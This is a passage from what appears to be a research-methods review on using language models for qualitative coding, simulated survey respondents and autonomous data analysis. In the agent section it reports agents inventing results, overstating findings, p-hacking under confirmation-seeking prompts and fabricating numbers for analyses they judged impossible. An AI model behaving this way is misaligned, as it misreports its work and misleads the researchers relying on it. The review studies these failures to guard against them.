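Models do better in blind comparisons. Martinez Montes and colleagues showed four experts 24 passages from interviews about software engineers' well-being, each with one set of labels from people and one from a model. The experts chose the model's labels in 58 of 95 judgements, or 61%. A majority preferred the model's labels on 12 passages and the people's on 6, and the other 6 were tied. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four. The experts liked the clear wording of the model's labels,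 but they also found that models broke accounts into fragments and missed meanings below the surface. The prompt had asked for surface meanings, so the test doesn't show how well the models could have done with deeper ones.

Markelius, Dogan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 disabled students about a robot and a voice assistant that offered support at university. In *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations*, a researcher with expertise in disability and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each analysed the interviews using Braun and Clarke's six phases of thematic analysis. Agreement between their groupings of passages was only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The model had no equivalent to the researcher's theme about power and control, and the passages in that theme were scattered across three of the model's themes.

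One student worried that robots might carry "sexism, racism, and ableism". The human label was "Concern over ableism and other biases", while the model's was "Concern about AI bias and discrimination", which leaves out ableism, the most important word in a study of disability. Another student described being overwhelmed by the robot's moving hands as someone with anxiety, and the model turned this into a statement about "anxious users". Markelius and colleagues also fault the model for labelling one passage as a wish for practical help when the human label was "Sense of being listened to", but that student did ask for help with an essay, so the model's label was reasonable. Only six passages were rated, by one researcher on the team who knew which labels came from the model.

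The figure of 0.23 is also hard to interpret without a second human analysis. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five AI systems agreed with trained people much less than the people agreed with one another when labelling 2,560 messages from educators, but an expert who did not know the source of the labels preferred the AI and human labels about equally often. The messages were short and the codebook was fixed, so the result may not carry over to life stories. It does show that a model can differ from people without being worse.

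Differences between experts can be informative. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, asked six experts to name the main values expressed in 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. The experts' agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. The best of four open-weight models came close to the experts in choosing the top three values, but all four named "security" much more often than the experts did. Two of the models also varied less across differently worded prompts than the experts varied among themselves. A researcher who relied on either of those two would underestimate how much experts' readings of the interviews differ.

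Researchers who use a model as a second reader may not get a new interpretation by assigning it a different perspective. Dhanoa and colleagues asked Copilot to analyse their interviews as an education scientist, a healthcare professional and a five-year-old, then to apply different theoretical approaches. The results barely changed. Other models may do better, but an ethnographer who requests a feminist or a Marxist reading should check that the interpretation has changed and not only the vocabulary.

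*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on field notes. They tested seven models on 567 published descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. Average F1 scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, far too low for unsupervised use. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers state outright, such as dancing, but all of them scored below 0.30 on features that a reader has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. Private notes are probably harder still, because ethnographers write them for someone who was there and can leave more unstated.

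Better models could weaken all of these objections. The evidence so far supports using models to propose labels that a researcher then reviews, but gives little support for accepting the themes they generate.

### Arguments that would hold for any model

If the claim that models cannot make meaning is about the quality of their output, the comparisons above can test it, but they cannot test a claim about understanding. De Paoli follows Alan Turing in setting the question of understanding aside. That question also matters less than the signatories suggest when the researcher makes the final judgement, just as a child's chance remark can give an ethnographer an idea whether or not the child understood it.

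The argument from position is sound by definition. A model did not sit in the café and has no relationship with the shopkeeper, so it cannot be the reflexive researcher, however well it writes. This rules out handing the analysis over to a model, but it doesn't show that an ethnographer who has formed an interpretation should ignore a model's objections to it.

The strongest argument against using a model is that it distances researchers from their material. Labelling passages by hand is slow, but ethnographers develop much of their understanding while doing it. A better model makes this problem worse because researchers have less reason to return to the notes. Teams that leave the labelling to human assistants lose understanding in a similar way, so the objection isn't unique to AI. It is strongest for the first three phases and much weaker for a search for counter-evidence once the ethnographer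 has an interpretation to defend.

The need for reflexivity also undermines the case for using AI to interpret very large datasets. If nobody has read a set of 50,000 posts, the researcher has little to be reflexive about. The honest options are to read a sample closely and interpret that, or to call the larger exercise annotation and validate it as such.

Opacity would also remain a problem with a better model. De Paoli replies that people trust aeroplanes without knowing how they work, but aeroplanes have a safety record, and there is no comparable test for interpretation. A researcher who reads the passage can still judge a proposed label without knowing how the model produced it, so opacity does harm mainly when the model decides which passages the researcher sees.

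The environmental and labour objections concern how companies build and run their models, not the quality of the analysis, so they apply equally to the survey researcher's 20,000 labels. Anyone who rejects AI in reflexive research for these reasons should also hesitate to use it to edit a paper.

### Questions for a supervisor or reviewer

- Is this interpretation or annotation? A study that calls itself reflexive but offers a kappa as proof of quality has confused two standards.
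- What had the researcher read before seeing the model's output? Dated notes from the first reading can answer this.
- Which of the model's suggestions did the researcher reject, and why? If the final themes closely match the model's first list, the researcher probably did little interpreting.
- Does every quotation appear in the transcripts, and do the quotations come from many participants and from late in the interviews as well as early?
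- Do the labels keep the participants' own terms where those terms matter, as "ableism" did?
- Who checked the translation of key passages against the original?
- Can someone else retrace the steps? Lu and Rodriguez-Ramirez (2026), in *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer*, offer a free tool that stores the prompt, input and output for every segment. Such a record shows what the model produced, but only the researcher's notes can show why a label survived.
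- Did participants agree to this use of their words, and where did the transcripts go?

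## Simulating participants

Some researchers ask a model to answer questions in place of people, rather than only to interview people or label what they write. The immigration team could describe 1,500 invented residents to a model, ask how each would feel about a reception centre, and have a complete dataset the same afternoon. Researchers call such outputs simulated participants, or silicon samples. A digital twin is a simulated participant that represents one real person, based on their earlier answers or interviews.

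### From short descriptions to digital twins

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling" in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They turned the characteristics of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, into short descriptions. GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, used these descriptions to predict how each person had voted. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of early tests, the predictions correlated with real votes at 0.90 to 0.94, but the method failed for independents.

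Party loyalty explains most American votes, so a person's vote is easy to predict from a description that includes their party. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the harder task of predicting how warmly respondents to the same survey felt towards various groups. Its answers varied much less than the real ones, and the same prompt gave different results over three months. When the researchers used the answers in regressions, 48% of the coefficients were wrong, and some had the wrong sign.

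Digital twins give the model far more information about each person. For each of about 1,000 people, Park and colleagues (2024) put the transcript of an in-depth interview into the prompt. The twins reproduced these people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This figure is a ratio, so twins that matched 68% of people's answers would score 85% if the people repeated 80% of their own.

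Other twins come from long questionnaires. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, describe a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. A final round repeated some questions to measure how consistently people answer. To build a twin, a researcher puts one person's answers (about 128,000 characters) into the prompt, adds a new question with its response options, and asks the model to answer as that person would. Software repeats this for everyone in the dataset.

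This takes a lot of fieldwork. Each participant spent almost two and a half hours on the questions and received $37, which comes to about $76,000 in total for those who finished. Researchers can then ask the same twins any number of new questions without fatigue or dropout, but copying a real person also raises issues of consent and ethics approval.

### Four different aims

A model may accurately estimate the national average on a well-known survey question but fail to predict one person's answer. Researchers therefore need to test a simulation on the task they want it for.

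| Aim | What the immigration team might ask | A fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Population average | What share of residents supports the centre? | A good survey on a question that pollsters have not asked before |
| Subgroup | How do recent arrivals differ from long-term residents? | Whether the model beats giving every group the overall average |
| One person | What would this shopkeeper answer? | The shopkeeper's own answer, and a guess from age, sex and party alone |
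| Treatment effect | Does a letter from the mayor reduce hostility? | Experiments whose results the model cannot have seen |

### Population averages

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) built the strongest simulated poll they could. Their software drew 1,000 adult citizens from American census records. Statistical models trained on data from about 15,000 earlier survey respondents predicted each citizen's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each citizen was to choose each answer to 16 political questions. The simulated percentages differed from real survey results by 6.6 percentage points on average, but the error varied widely between questions.

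| Question | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

The model's training data probably includes many of the thousands of published poll results on presidential approval, but nobody has polled the immigration team's towns about a centre that does not exist yet. Verasight's earlier test, *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, was off by 11.3 points on attitudes to immigration, although the prompts included voting records and an opinion on another policy. A later version was off by 14.5 points on 52 mostly non-political questions.

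Simulating more people barely improves accuracy. When Morris and colleagues went from 500 simulated citizens to 5,000, the average error fell from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A random sample of 1,000 real people has an average error of a little over one point from chance alone, and a larger sample reduces that error. But if the model overstates support by seven points, simulating a million residents won't correct it.

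Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it gains if simulation fails. But it did run one test that rules out leakage, because the results did not exist yet. In *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the same three researchers used GPT-6 Sol to forecast 14 races and fixed the forecasts five weeks before the vote. The forecasts missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points and picked 9 winners, while the polling averages of the same date missed by 6.4 points and picked 10. With only 14 races, that gap could easily be chance. But elections are a favourable case for simulation, and the researchers had already adjusted their simulated voters to the 2024 results and to survey figures on party identification, so the simulation still depended on surveys of real people.

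The academic evidence points the same way. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 preregistered studies, many of them new, that compared people from Toubia's dataset with their digital twins. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking about ten people at random would give a similarly good estimate of the human average. Twins with all 500 answers in the prompt estimated it no better than simulated people with only 14 demographic details.

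### Subgroups

An overall figure can look right because errors cancel out. Suppose a town has two equal groups, and 80% of one and 20% of the other support the centre. If the model estimates 65% and 35%, it is off by 15 points for each group but exactly right for the town.

Morris and colleagues found this pattern for political parties. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model put all three groups too close to an even split. The Pew Research Center found the opposite for demographic groups. Its *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. In Chapekis and colleagues' *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, the errors were especially large for Republicans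 and Black adults.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Overall, their answers for each group were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's average. That benchmark is demanding, because a team without a survey wouldn't have the average, but it shows that the models' information about groups did more harm than good. Since the direction of the error varies by topic, researchers can't correct it by widening or narrowing every gap.

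Models are least accurate at simulating people who rarely answer surveys, the group for which some researchers hope to use them. In Ratto's study, errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Other researchers found that accuracy fell sharply for unusual combinations such as Black Republicans. The immigration team would face the same problem with recent arrivals, who are likely to be missing from its postal sample. Simulated answers would fill in the missing data without providing evidence about these people.

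### One person's answers

Peng's mega-study is the most informative test of individual twins because it compares each twin with the person it represents. It measures accuracy as one minus the average error as a share of the scale. The twins scored 75%, but random answers scored 63%. People who repeated earlier questions scored 82%, though on different tasks. On a seven-point scale where people choose 3, 4 or 5 equally often, a program that always answers 4 would score 89% without distinguishing between people.

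Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins who give higher answers. In the mega-study it averaged about 0.2. At that level, comparing their twins' answers would correctly identify the more hostile of two randomly chosen residents about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation could not reach 1 because people don't answer consistently themselves, but 0.2 is still low.

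The detailed personal data did improve the correlation. On a question about lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographic details to 0.56 with all the answers. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 89% to 91%. Twins did better on personality and social questions than on political ones. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

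In a test with the 2024 Taiwan Election and Democratization Study, three open-weight models received a person's answers to one part of the survey and predicted the same person's answers to another part. They were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a random forest, a standard machine learning method, trained on people from the same population. This is a good result for models without such training. But accuracy ranged from 67% on partisan attitudes to 23% on sovereignty, a topic of particular interest to political scientists.

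Twins' answers are also too similar to one another. In the mega-study, they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is partly because the best guesses are averages. Someone who knows only a resident's age, for example, should guess the average answer for that age, and such guesses vary less than the residents' actual answers. The random forest in Taiwan had the same defect. Making the best guess for each person therefore produces a population that looks too uniform, while adding realistic variety makes more of the individual guesses wrong.

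### Treatment effects

To simulate an experiment, researchers describe the treatment to one group of simulated people and give another group a comparison text, then calculate the difference between the groups' average answers. The immigration team might give half of its simulated residents a letter from the mayor that explains the plans for the centre. A simulation could match residents' current opinions and still get their reaction to the letter wrong, so researchers need separate evidence that it can estimate treatment effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point.

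The strongest evidence for simulating participants comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) in *Nature*. They collected an archive of 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples in the United States, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to the materials in each experiment. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different version of the archive. The predicted effects were systematically too large.

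The researchers also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, which compare many interventions, often aimed at the same outcome. Across 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Ranking similar interventions, such as twenty versions of a letter, is harder than telling a strong treatment in one study from a weak one in another.

The choice of model can greatly affect accuracy. In a separate test on one large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception, GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89 and GPT-3.5's at 0.07, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

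### Ruling out leakage

Leakage is most likely with classic experiments, because textbooks describe them repeatedly. Early studies of digital twins relied on known experiments and surveys. Even so, the twins in Toubia's dataset reproduced only about half of the effects.

Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for leakage by separately analysing studies that were not public before GPT-4's training cut-off. The correlations remained high, so recall can't explain the result. But new experiments often resemble older ones, and the model may be generalising from them. This is a legitimate way to forecast, and human experts do it too, but success with familiar kinds of treatment does not show how well the model would predict the effects of an unfamiliar one.

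The check also becomes unreliable for newer models, which may have trained on the results of those 70 experiments, so researchers can't trust a 2026 model's score on the same archive. Testing a new model properly requires experiments that are still unpublished. The simplest method is to record the forecasts before the outcome exists, as Verasight did for the Senate races. The model must also have no access to a search engine, because it could find the results there.

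### Why a high correlation can mislead

Correlation measures whether predicted and real effects rise and fall together, not whether they are the same size. If every prediction is exactly twice the true effect, the correlation is still a perfect 1.

This matters when researchers use a prediction to plan a study. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study needs about 400 people in each of its two groups, treatment and comparison. An effect half that size requires four times as many people, about 1,600 per group. Suppose the mayor's letter reduces hostility by 0.1 standard deviations and the model predicts 0.2. A team that trusts the model will recruit 400 residents per group and have only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect. If it does detect one, its estimate will be at least 0.14, because smaller estimates are not statistically significant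 in a study of that size. The published effect will then be at least 40% too large, and it may seem to confirm the model's prediction.

Halving every prediction would not be a safe remedy, because models can also underestimate effects. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o mini predicted how often readers would click on different versions of news headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on real readers. The predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect. If the same shrinkage applied to the mayor's letter, a predicted effect of 0.2 would mean a true effect of about 0.5.

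A model can also predict effects where people show none. Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the original main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. If both figures applied to one model, it would be about as likely to produce a significant result whether or not people had shown the effect. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, but that is unlikely to explain a rate this high. Researchers can also make even a tiny difference significant by generating more answers, so significance means little in a simulation.

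### Can a simulation replace people in a new setting?

Many researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it without human participants in a related one. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "validate-then-simulate" in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. The evidence they list for it includes findings that judges cannot tell simulated answers from real ones and that simulated choices fit economic theory, though models often fit such theories better than people do. None of this evidence guarantees that the model's errors are unrelated to the effect under study. As with annotation, a model can be accurate on average and still favour one group or treatment.

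Spotify's researchers identify two assumptions needed to substitute model predictions for human responses. Surrogacy means that the model's prediction captures everything about a treatment that affects how people respond. This fails if residents react to the mayor's name on the letter but the model's prediction depends only on the wording. Comparability means that the relationship between predictions and real responses is the same in the new setting as in the old one. This fails if the team calibrates its model in 2025 and a violent incident in 2026 changes how residents read any official letter.

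Researchers can partly check both assumptions against past experiments. On the headline data, a simple linear correction failed this check, while more flexible machine learning methods passed. But headlines are close to an ideal case because the archive contains thousands of similar tests. To check the assumptions for an untried treatment, researchers would have to observe people's reactions, which means collecting the data the simulation was supposed to replace.

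This argument seems right to me only in the form Hullman and colleagues give it, as an objection to confirmatory research, which is meant to settle whether a hypothesis holds.

 

Optimists can fairly point out that researchers routinely extrapolate from one setting to another. They apply findings from students to the general public and choose which letters to test on a hunch. A model that forecasts as well as pooled experts improves on the hunch at very little cost. Extrapolating from one group of people to another is still safer, because both groups can have the reactions being studied, such as resentment of a mayor.

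Optimists also expect the models to improve. In *Social Science Moves In Silico*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researcher Anthis predicts that another year of work could bring substantial gains. One promising route is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues used 2.9 million responses by 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies not used in its training, their small open-weight model came 26% closer to the distribution of human answers than it had before fine-tuning, or 36% in the conference version of the paper. It also outperformed the much larger GPT-4o.

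The improvement was 71% when the model had trained on some conditions of a study and had to predict the others. Fine-tuning therefore helps most when researchers already have human data from the same experiment, which fits Hullman and colleagues' argument. The benefit doesn't always carry over to other tasks. Peng and colleagues tried to build twins on Centaur, an existing model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and found its performance unsatisfactory, though they suspect that their own formatting or Centaur's older base model may be to blame.

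Other objections do not depend on accuracy. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024), in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, point out that statisticians have long produced synthetic data, for example to publish census records without exposing anyone. Statisticians design such data to preserve known properties of a real dataset and can check it against that dataset. Developers, by contrast, train language models to predict text, using data that outsiders can rarely inspect. Rossi and colleagues also criticise researchers who describe simulated social media users as "triggered" or upset by a post. Similarly, a simulated resident's explanation for opposing the centre is not evidence of any real resident's motives.

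The Pew Research Center accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. This matters most when a survey gives people a say, because a council that approves a centre on the basis of simulated residents' support has not consulted anyone.

### Where simulation is defensible

Hullman and colleagues consider it sound to "simulate-then-validate", using a simulation to help decide what to test on people. The immigration team could run its questionnaire on simulated residents before the pilot to find missing response options or a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. The team should still pilot with people, since a model will usually understand a clumsy sentence that confuses a tired respondent.

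A simulation can also help to choose among interventions, because a ranking doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effects. Suppose the team drafts twelve letters whose true effects average 0.10 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.05. If predicted and true effects correlate at 0.4, the letter that the model ranks first will have a true effect of about 0.13 on average, compared with 0.10 for a letter picked at random and about 0.18 for the best of the twelve. The forecast helps, but the team should test several of the top letters, plus one or two that the model ranked low, to see whether the ranking holds. It should base the sample size on the smallest effect that would matter to the council, not on the model's prediction.

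Ashokkumar and colleagues also assessed whether forecasts can identify published findings that need replication. A finding is a reasonable candidate if its reported effect is far larger than the predicted one. Leakage makes this less reliable, because a model trained on the published result will tend to predict a similar one.

Simulations involve as many researcher degrees of freedom as annotation does. In one test, changing only the order of the facts about respondents in a prompt moved overall results by ten percentage points or more. As with annotation, the remedy is to register the models and prompts in advance and report every result.

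In confirmatory research, the defensible method is to combine model predictions with human data. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, analyse randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for every participant but real outcomes for only some. The method uses the human data to correct the predictions, much as researchers use a human-labelled sample to correct a model's annotations. Researchers can design their experiments to meet the conditions the method requires.

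Here too, poor predictions limit the benefit. With unlimited predictions and the best possible weighting, the effective size of the human sample grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the predictions and people's answers within each arm.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | 1,000 real participants are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,040 |
| 0.5 | 1,330 |
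| 0.8 | 2,780 |

The working paper's correlation of 0.85 compares the effects of different treatments, not the answers of different people, so it doesn't belong in this table. The relevant correlation is closer to the 0.2 that Peng's twins reached, which would save the team about 40 interviews in 1,000. Peng and colleagues estimate that an ordinary machine learning model could match that with outcomes from about 180 participants, fewer than the team would recruit for its experiment anyway.

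## Delegating data analysis to AI agents

The immigration team has now surveyed residents in 30 towns twice, and half of the towns received a reception centre between the two surveys. The team wants to know whether the centres hardened attitudes. An agent given the data and that hypothesis can produce a finished analysis in about an hour.

### From data file to conclusion

An agent usually begins by listing the files and printing a few rows. It then writes a script that merges the two waves, recodes the answers and deals with missing values. It builds a measure of hostility, chooses a statistical model and runs it. If the script crashes, the agent corrects it and runs it again. Finally, it writes a report and states whether the data support the hypothesis. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents analyse the same financial data, and the median analysis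 took 53 minutes and cost about $3.

Unlike a crash, a questionable decision about missing values produces no error message. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked six models, 480 times in all, to clean a Canadian province's records of government appointments and run a regression on them. The output files nearly always had the right columns and plausible values, but the numbers differed between runs with the same model, prompt and settings, even at temperature zero. Most of the differences came from data-cleaning decisions, such as how to sort the records and which ones to include. Most runs showed no significant relationship, but the estimated slopes varied in size and sign, and a few runs would have supported a different conclusion.

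### What to decide and record

The team should make the important choices itself and write them down before an agent sees the data.

| Choice | What the team could fix | What may happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The exact survey items that measure hostility | One run measures views on immigration numbers, another measures feelings about neighbours |
| Comparison | Which towns without a centre to include | The agent drops towns that seem unusual, and the result changes |
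| Sample | Which residents count, and how to treat missing answers | Two runs analyse different people |
| Statistical model | The change in towns with a centre minus the change elsewhere, with standard errors grouped by town | The result looks more certain than it is |
| Verdict | "Support" only if the estimate is positive and its 95% interval excludes zero | The agent decides what counts as support after seeing the results |
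| Runs | How many runs, with which agents and prompts | Someone repeats the analysis until a result appeals |

The standard errors need grouping by town because a centre affects a whole town, and residents of the same town tend to resemble one another. If the team has 50 residents in each town and 5% of the variation in attitudes lies between towns, the correct standard error is √(1 + 49 × 0.05), or about 1.9, times the one that treats all residents as independent. An effect that appears to be 3.7 standard errors from zero is then only about 2 standard errors away.

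An agent's report is not a reliable record of what it did. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others recalled a published finding from training instead of analysing the data. The team therefore needs to keep the log of every command and its output, all scripts, any follow-up messages and the version of the agent software, along with the usual details of model and prompt. It should keep failed and discarded runs too. The original data should be read-only. Each run also needs its own folder, because Gao and Xiao found in a trial that agents could read one another's reports.

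### How varied the agents' methods are

Researchers gave the same data to many human teams before they tried this with AI agents. In a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave this task to Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5), 20 times each. In each run, the agent planned its own study, wrote the code and reached a verdict without human help. The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, chosen at random, except in the last row, which covers the 72 teams with a recorded verdict.

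| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical models per team or run | 17 | 18 | 53 |
| Estimates significantly below zero | 22% | 23% | 19% |
| Estimates not significantly different from zero | 59% | 61% | 77% |
| Estimates significantly above zero | 19% | 16% | 4% |
| Verdict: data support the hypothesis | 11% | 15% | 10% |

The agents' analyses varied rather than converging on one standard analysis, as some researchers had feared they would, but the agents did narrow some choices. Half of the Claude Code runs used the 13 countries from the study that started the debate, compared with a quarter of the human teams, and the agents rarely used all available countries. Claude Code also tended to include the number of immigrants in a country and the number arriving each year in the same model, which none of the 20 human teams did in its main analyses. If a whole field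 relied on one agent, these tendencies would recur across many studies.

Some of the agreement between agents and people on the answer may be leakage, because the agents could search the web and the results of the original study and of the human teams were already public.

Gao and Xiao's data were less familiar, and their experiment shows more clearly where the variation comes from. They had 150 agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6, study ten years of trading in one American fund. For one question, the agents had to determine whether the quoted spread had changed. The instructions defined this spread as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had fallen, typically by about 6% a year.

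Another question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it grew about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found that it fell about 5%. Both answers are correct, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the period. The agents disagreed because the question was ambiguous, and the team's question about "hostility" is at least as ambiguous.

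The choice of model also mattered, as 87% of the Sonnet agents used one standard measure of market efficiency and all of the Opus agents used another. No agent calculated changes from one period to the next, although 58% of the human teams in a similar earlier study had done so. Agents can therefore vary widely in their methods and still overlook an approach that people commonly use.

Gao and Xiao suggest running agents before a study to find out whether the question is precise enough, which seems a good use of about $60. If 20 agents measure hostility in different ways, the team has to choose a measure before the study begins. If they agree, the question may be clear, or the agents may tend to make the same choice regardless.

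### How easily the prompt changes the verdict

An agent may calculate correctly and still draw a conclusion that its results do not support. Alizadeh and colleagues mentioned the variety of methods in the title of an earlier draft, but in the current version they place the main risk in the step from estimates to conclusion.

They tested this step with two other prompts. In one, they asked the agent to act as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The estimates barely changed. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 5 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3, differences that could easily be due to chance.

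The other prompt asked the agent to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code then concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex did so in 5, up from 3. Yet the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%. A reader who saw only Claude Code's conclusions would therefore think the evidence had strengthened much more than it had.

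Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated what would count as support, such as four of six estimates being significantly negative. Under the selective prompt, only 8 did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis. But 18 of the 20 runs supported it, so at least 6 of the 8 with a rule did too. Only two conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. Writing down a rule is therefore not enough. Someone also has to check that the verdict follows it.

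The experiment covers one question, and the human teams received no similar instruction, so it doesn't show that people would resist one. The human teams' conclusions also matched their results only loosely, since the share of a team's estimates that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' verdicts.

Bertran and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs by four models on three datasets. The hypotheses concerned red cards for dark-skinned footballers, the effect of AI assistance on programming time, and television news and political views. The prompts specified the exact quantity to estimate but gave the agent one of five outlooks, from sceptical to strongly confirmation-seeking. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these two extremes, depending on the dataset. Describing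 the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

In both experiments, asking for supporting results had a large effect, while stating a belief had little. Researchers' ordinary phrasing often falls between the two. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested the phrase "I want to show" on 14 models, using simulated data on hospital prices before and after mergers. They built price rises into three of six departments, so that a sound overall analysis would find an average increase of about 2%. Some prompts asked the model to determine whether prices rose, and others asked it to show that they did or did not.

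The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt tended to shift most when the user wanted to show no increase. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects in that case. This seems to contradict Alizadeh's finding that the estimates remain stable. But Allen and Peterson counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero when averaging the estimates, so part of the shift may reflect changed conclusions rather than changed estimates. Their models also usually had to report one headline figure, which leaves more room for selection than a table of 53 estimates.

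The team's prompt should therefore ask whether the centres changed attitudes, without saying which result the team hopes for. Newer models have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, but Allen and Peterson's results give no reason to assume that more capable models are harder to steer.

### Searching for a significant result

Running analyses until one is statistically significant is called p-hacking. If centres have no effect, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. This chance is lower for tests on one dataset, because they use the same residents and similar measures. The next table shows the chance for 20 and 100 tests when every pair of tests is equally correlated.

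| Correlation between tests | 20 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 22% |

Correlation between tests lowers the chance of a false positive, but running more tests can raise it again. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 tests are more likely to produce at least one false positive than 20 independent tests. Such searches used to be limited by the time they took, since a research assistant might need weeks to run 100 analyses. In Alizadeh's experiment, one Claude Code run produced 107 estimates under the neutral prompt.

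Agents can also search through many comparisons when the researcher has no bad intent. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, describes giving Claude Code a dataset of 100 people and asking whether it contained interesting patterns. Claude Code compared all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that better-educated people had fewer monthly leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten variables has 45 pairs. If no variables were related and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 58%. The pattern may be real, but the p-value alone is weak evidence for it.

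A researcher can also p-hack by rerunning the agent until it produces the desired result. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs with the neutral prompt. At that rate, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one report that supports the hypothesis, and they would cost about $30 at Gao and Xiao's prices. Each report would look like an ordinary study, with its own plan and robustness checks.

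When a prompt openly asks for p-hacking, the response depends on the agent. Bertran and colleagues had a separate AI auditor look for invalid analyses. It rejected 23% of runs with the neutral prompt and 57% with the prompt that pushed hardest for confirmation. Under that prompt, agents also tried more analyses and overstated their findings far more often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rejection rate rose from 5% to 48%. Codex mostly resisted the pressure in Alizadeh's test. But in the companion paper *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), both Codex and Claude Code invented numbers for analyses they had correctly judged impossible when the prompt pressed them to confirm a published result.

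### Remedies and the evidence for them

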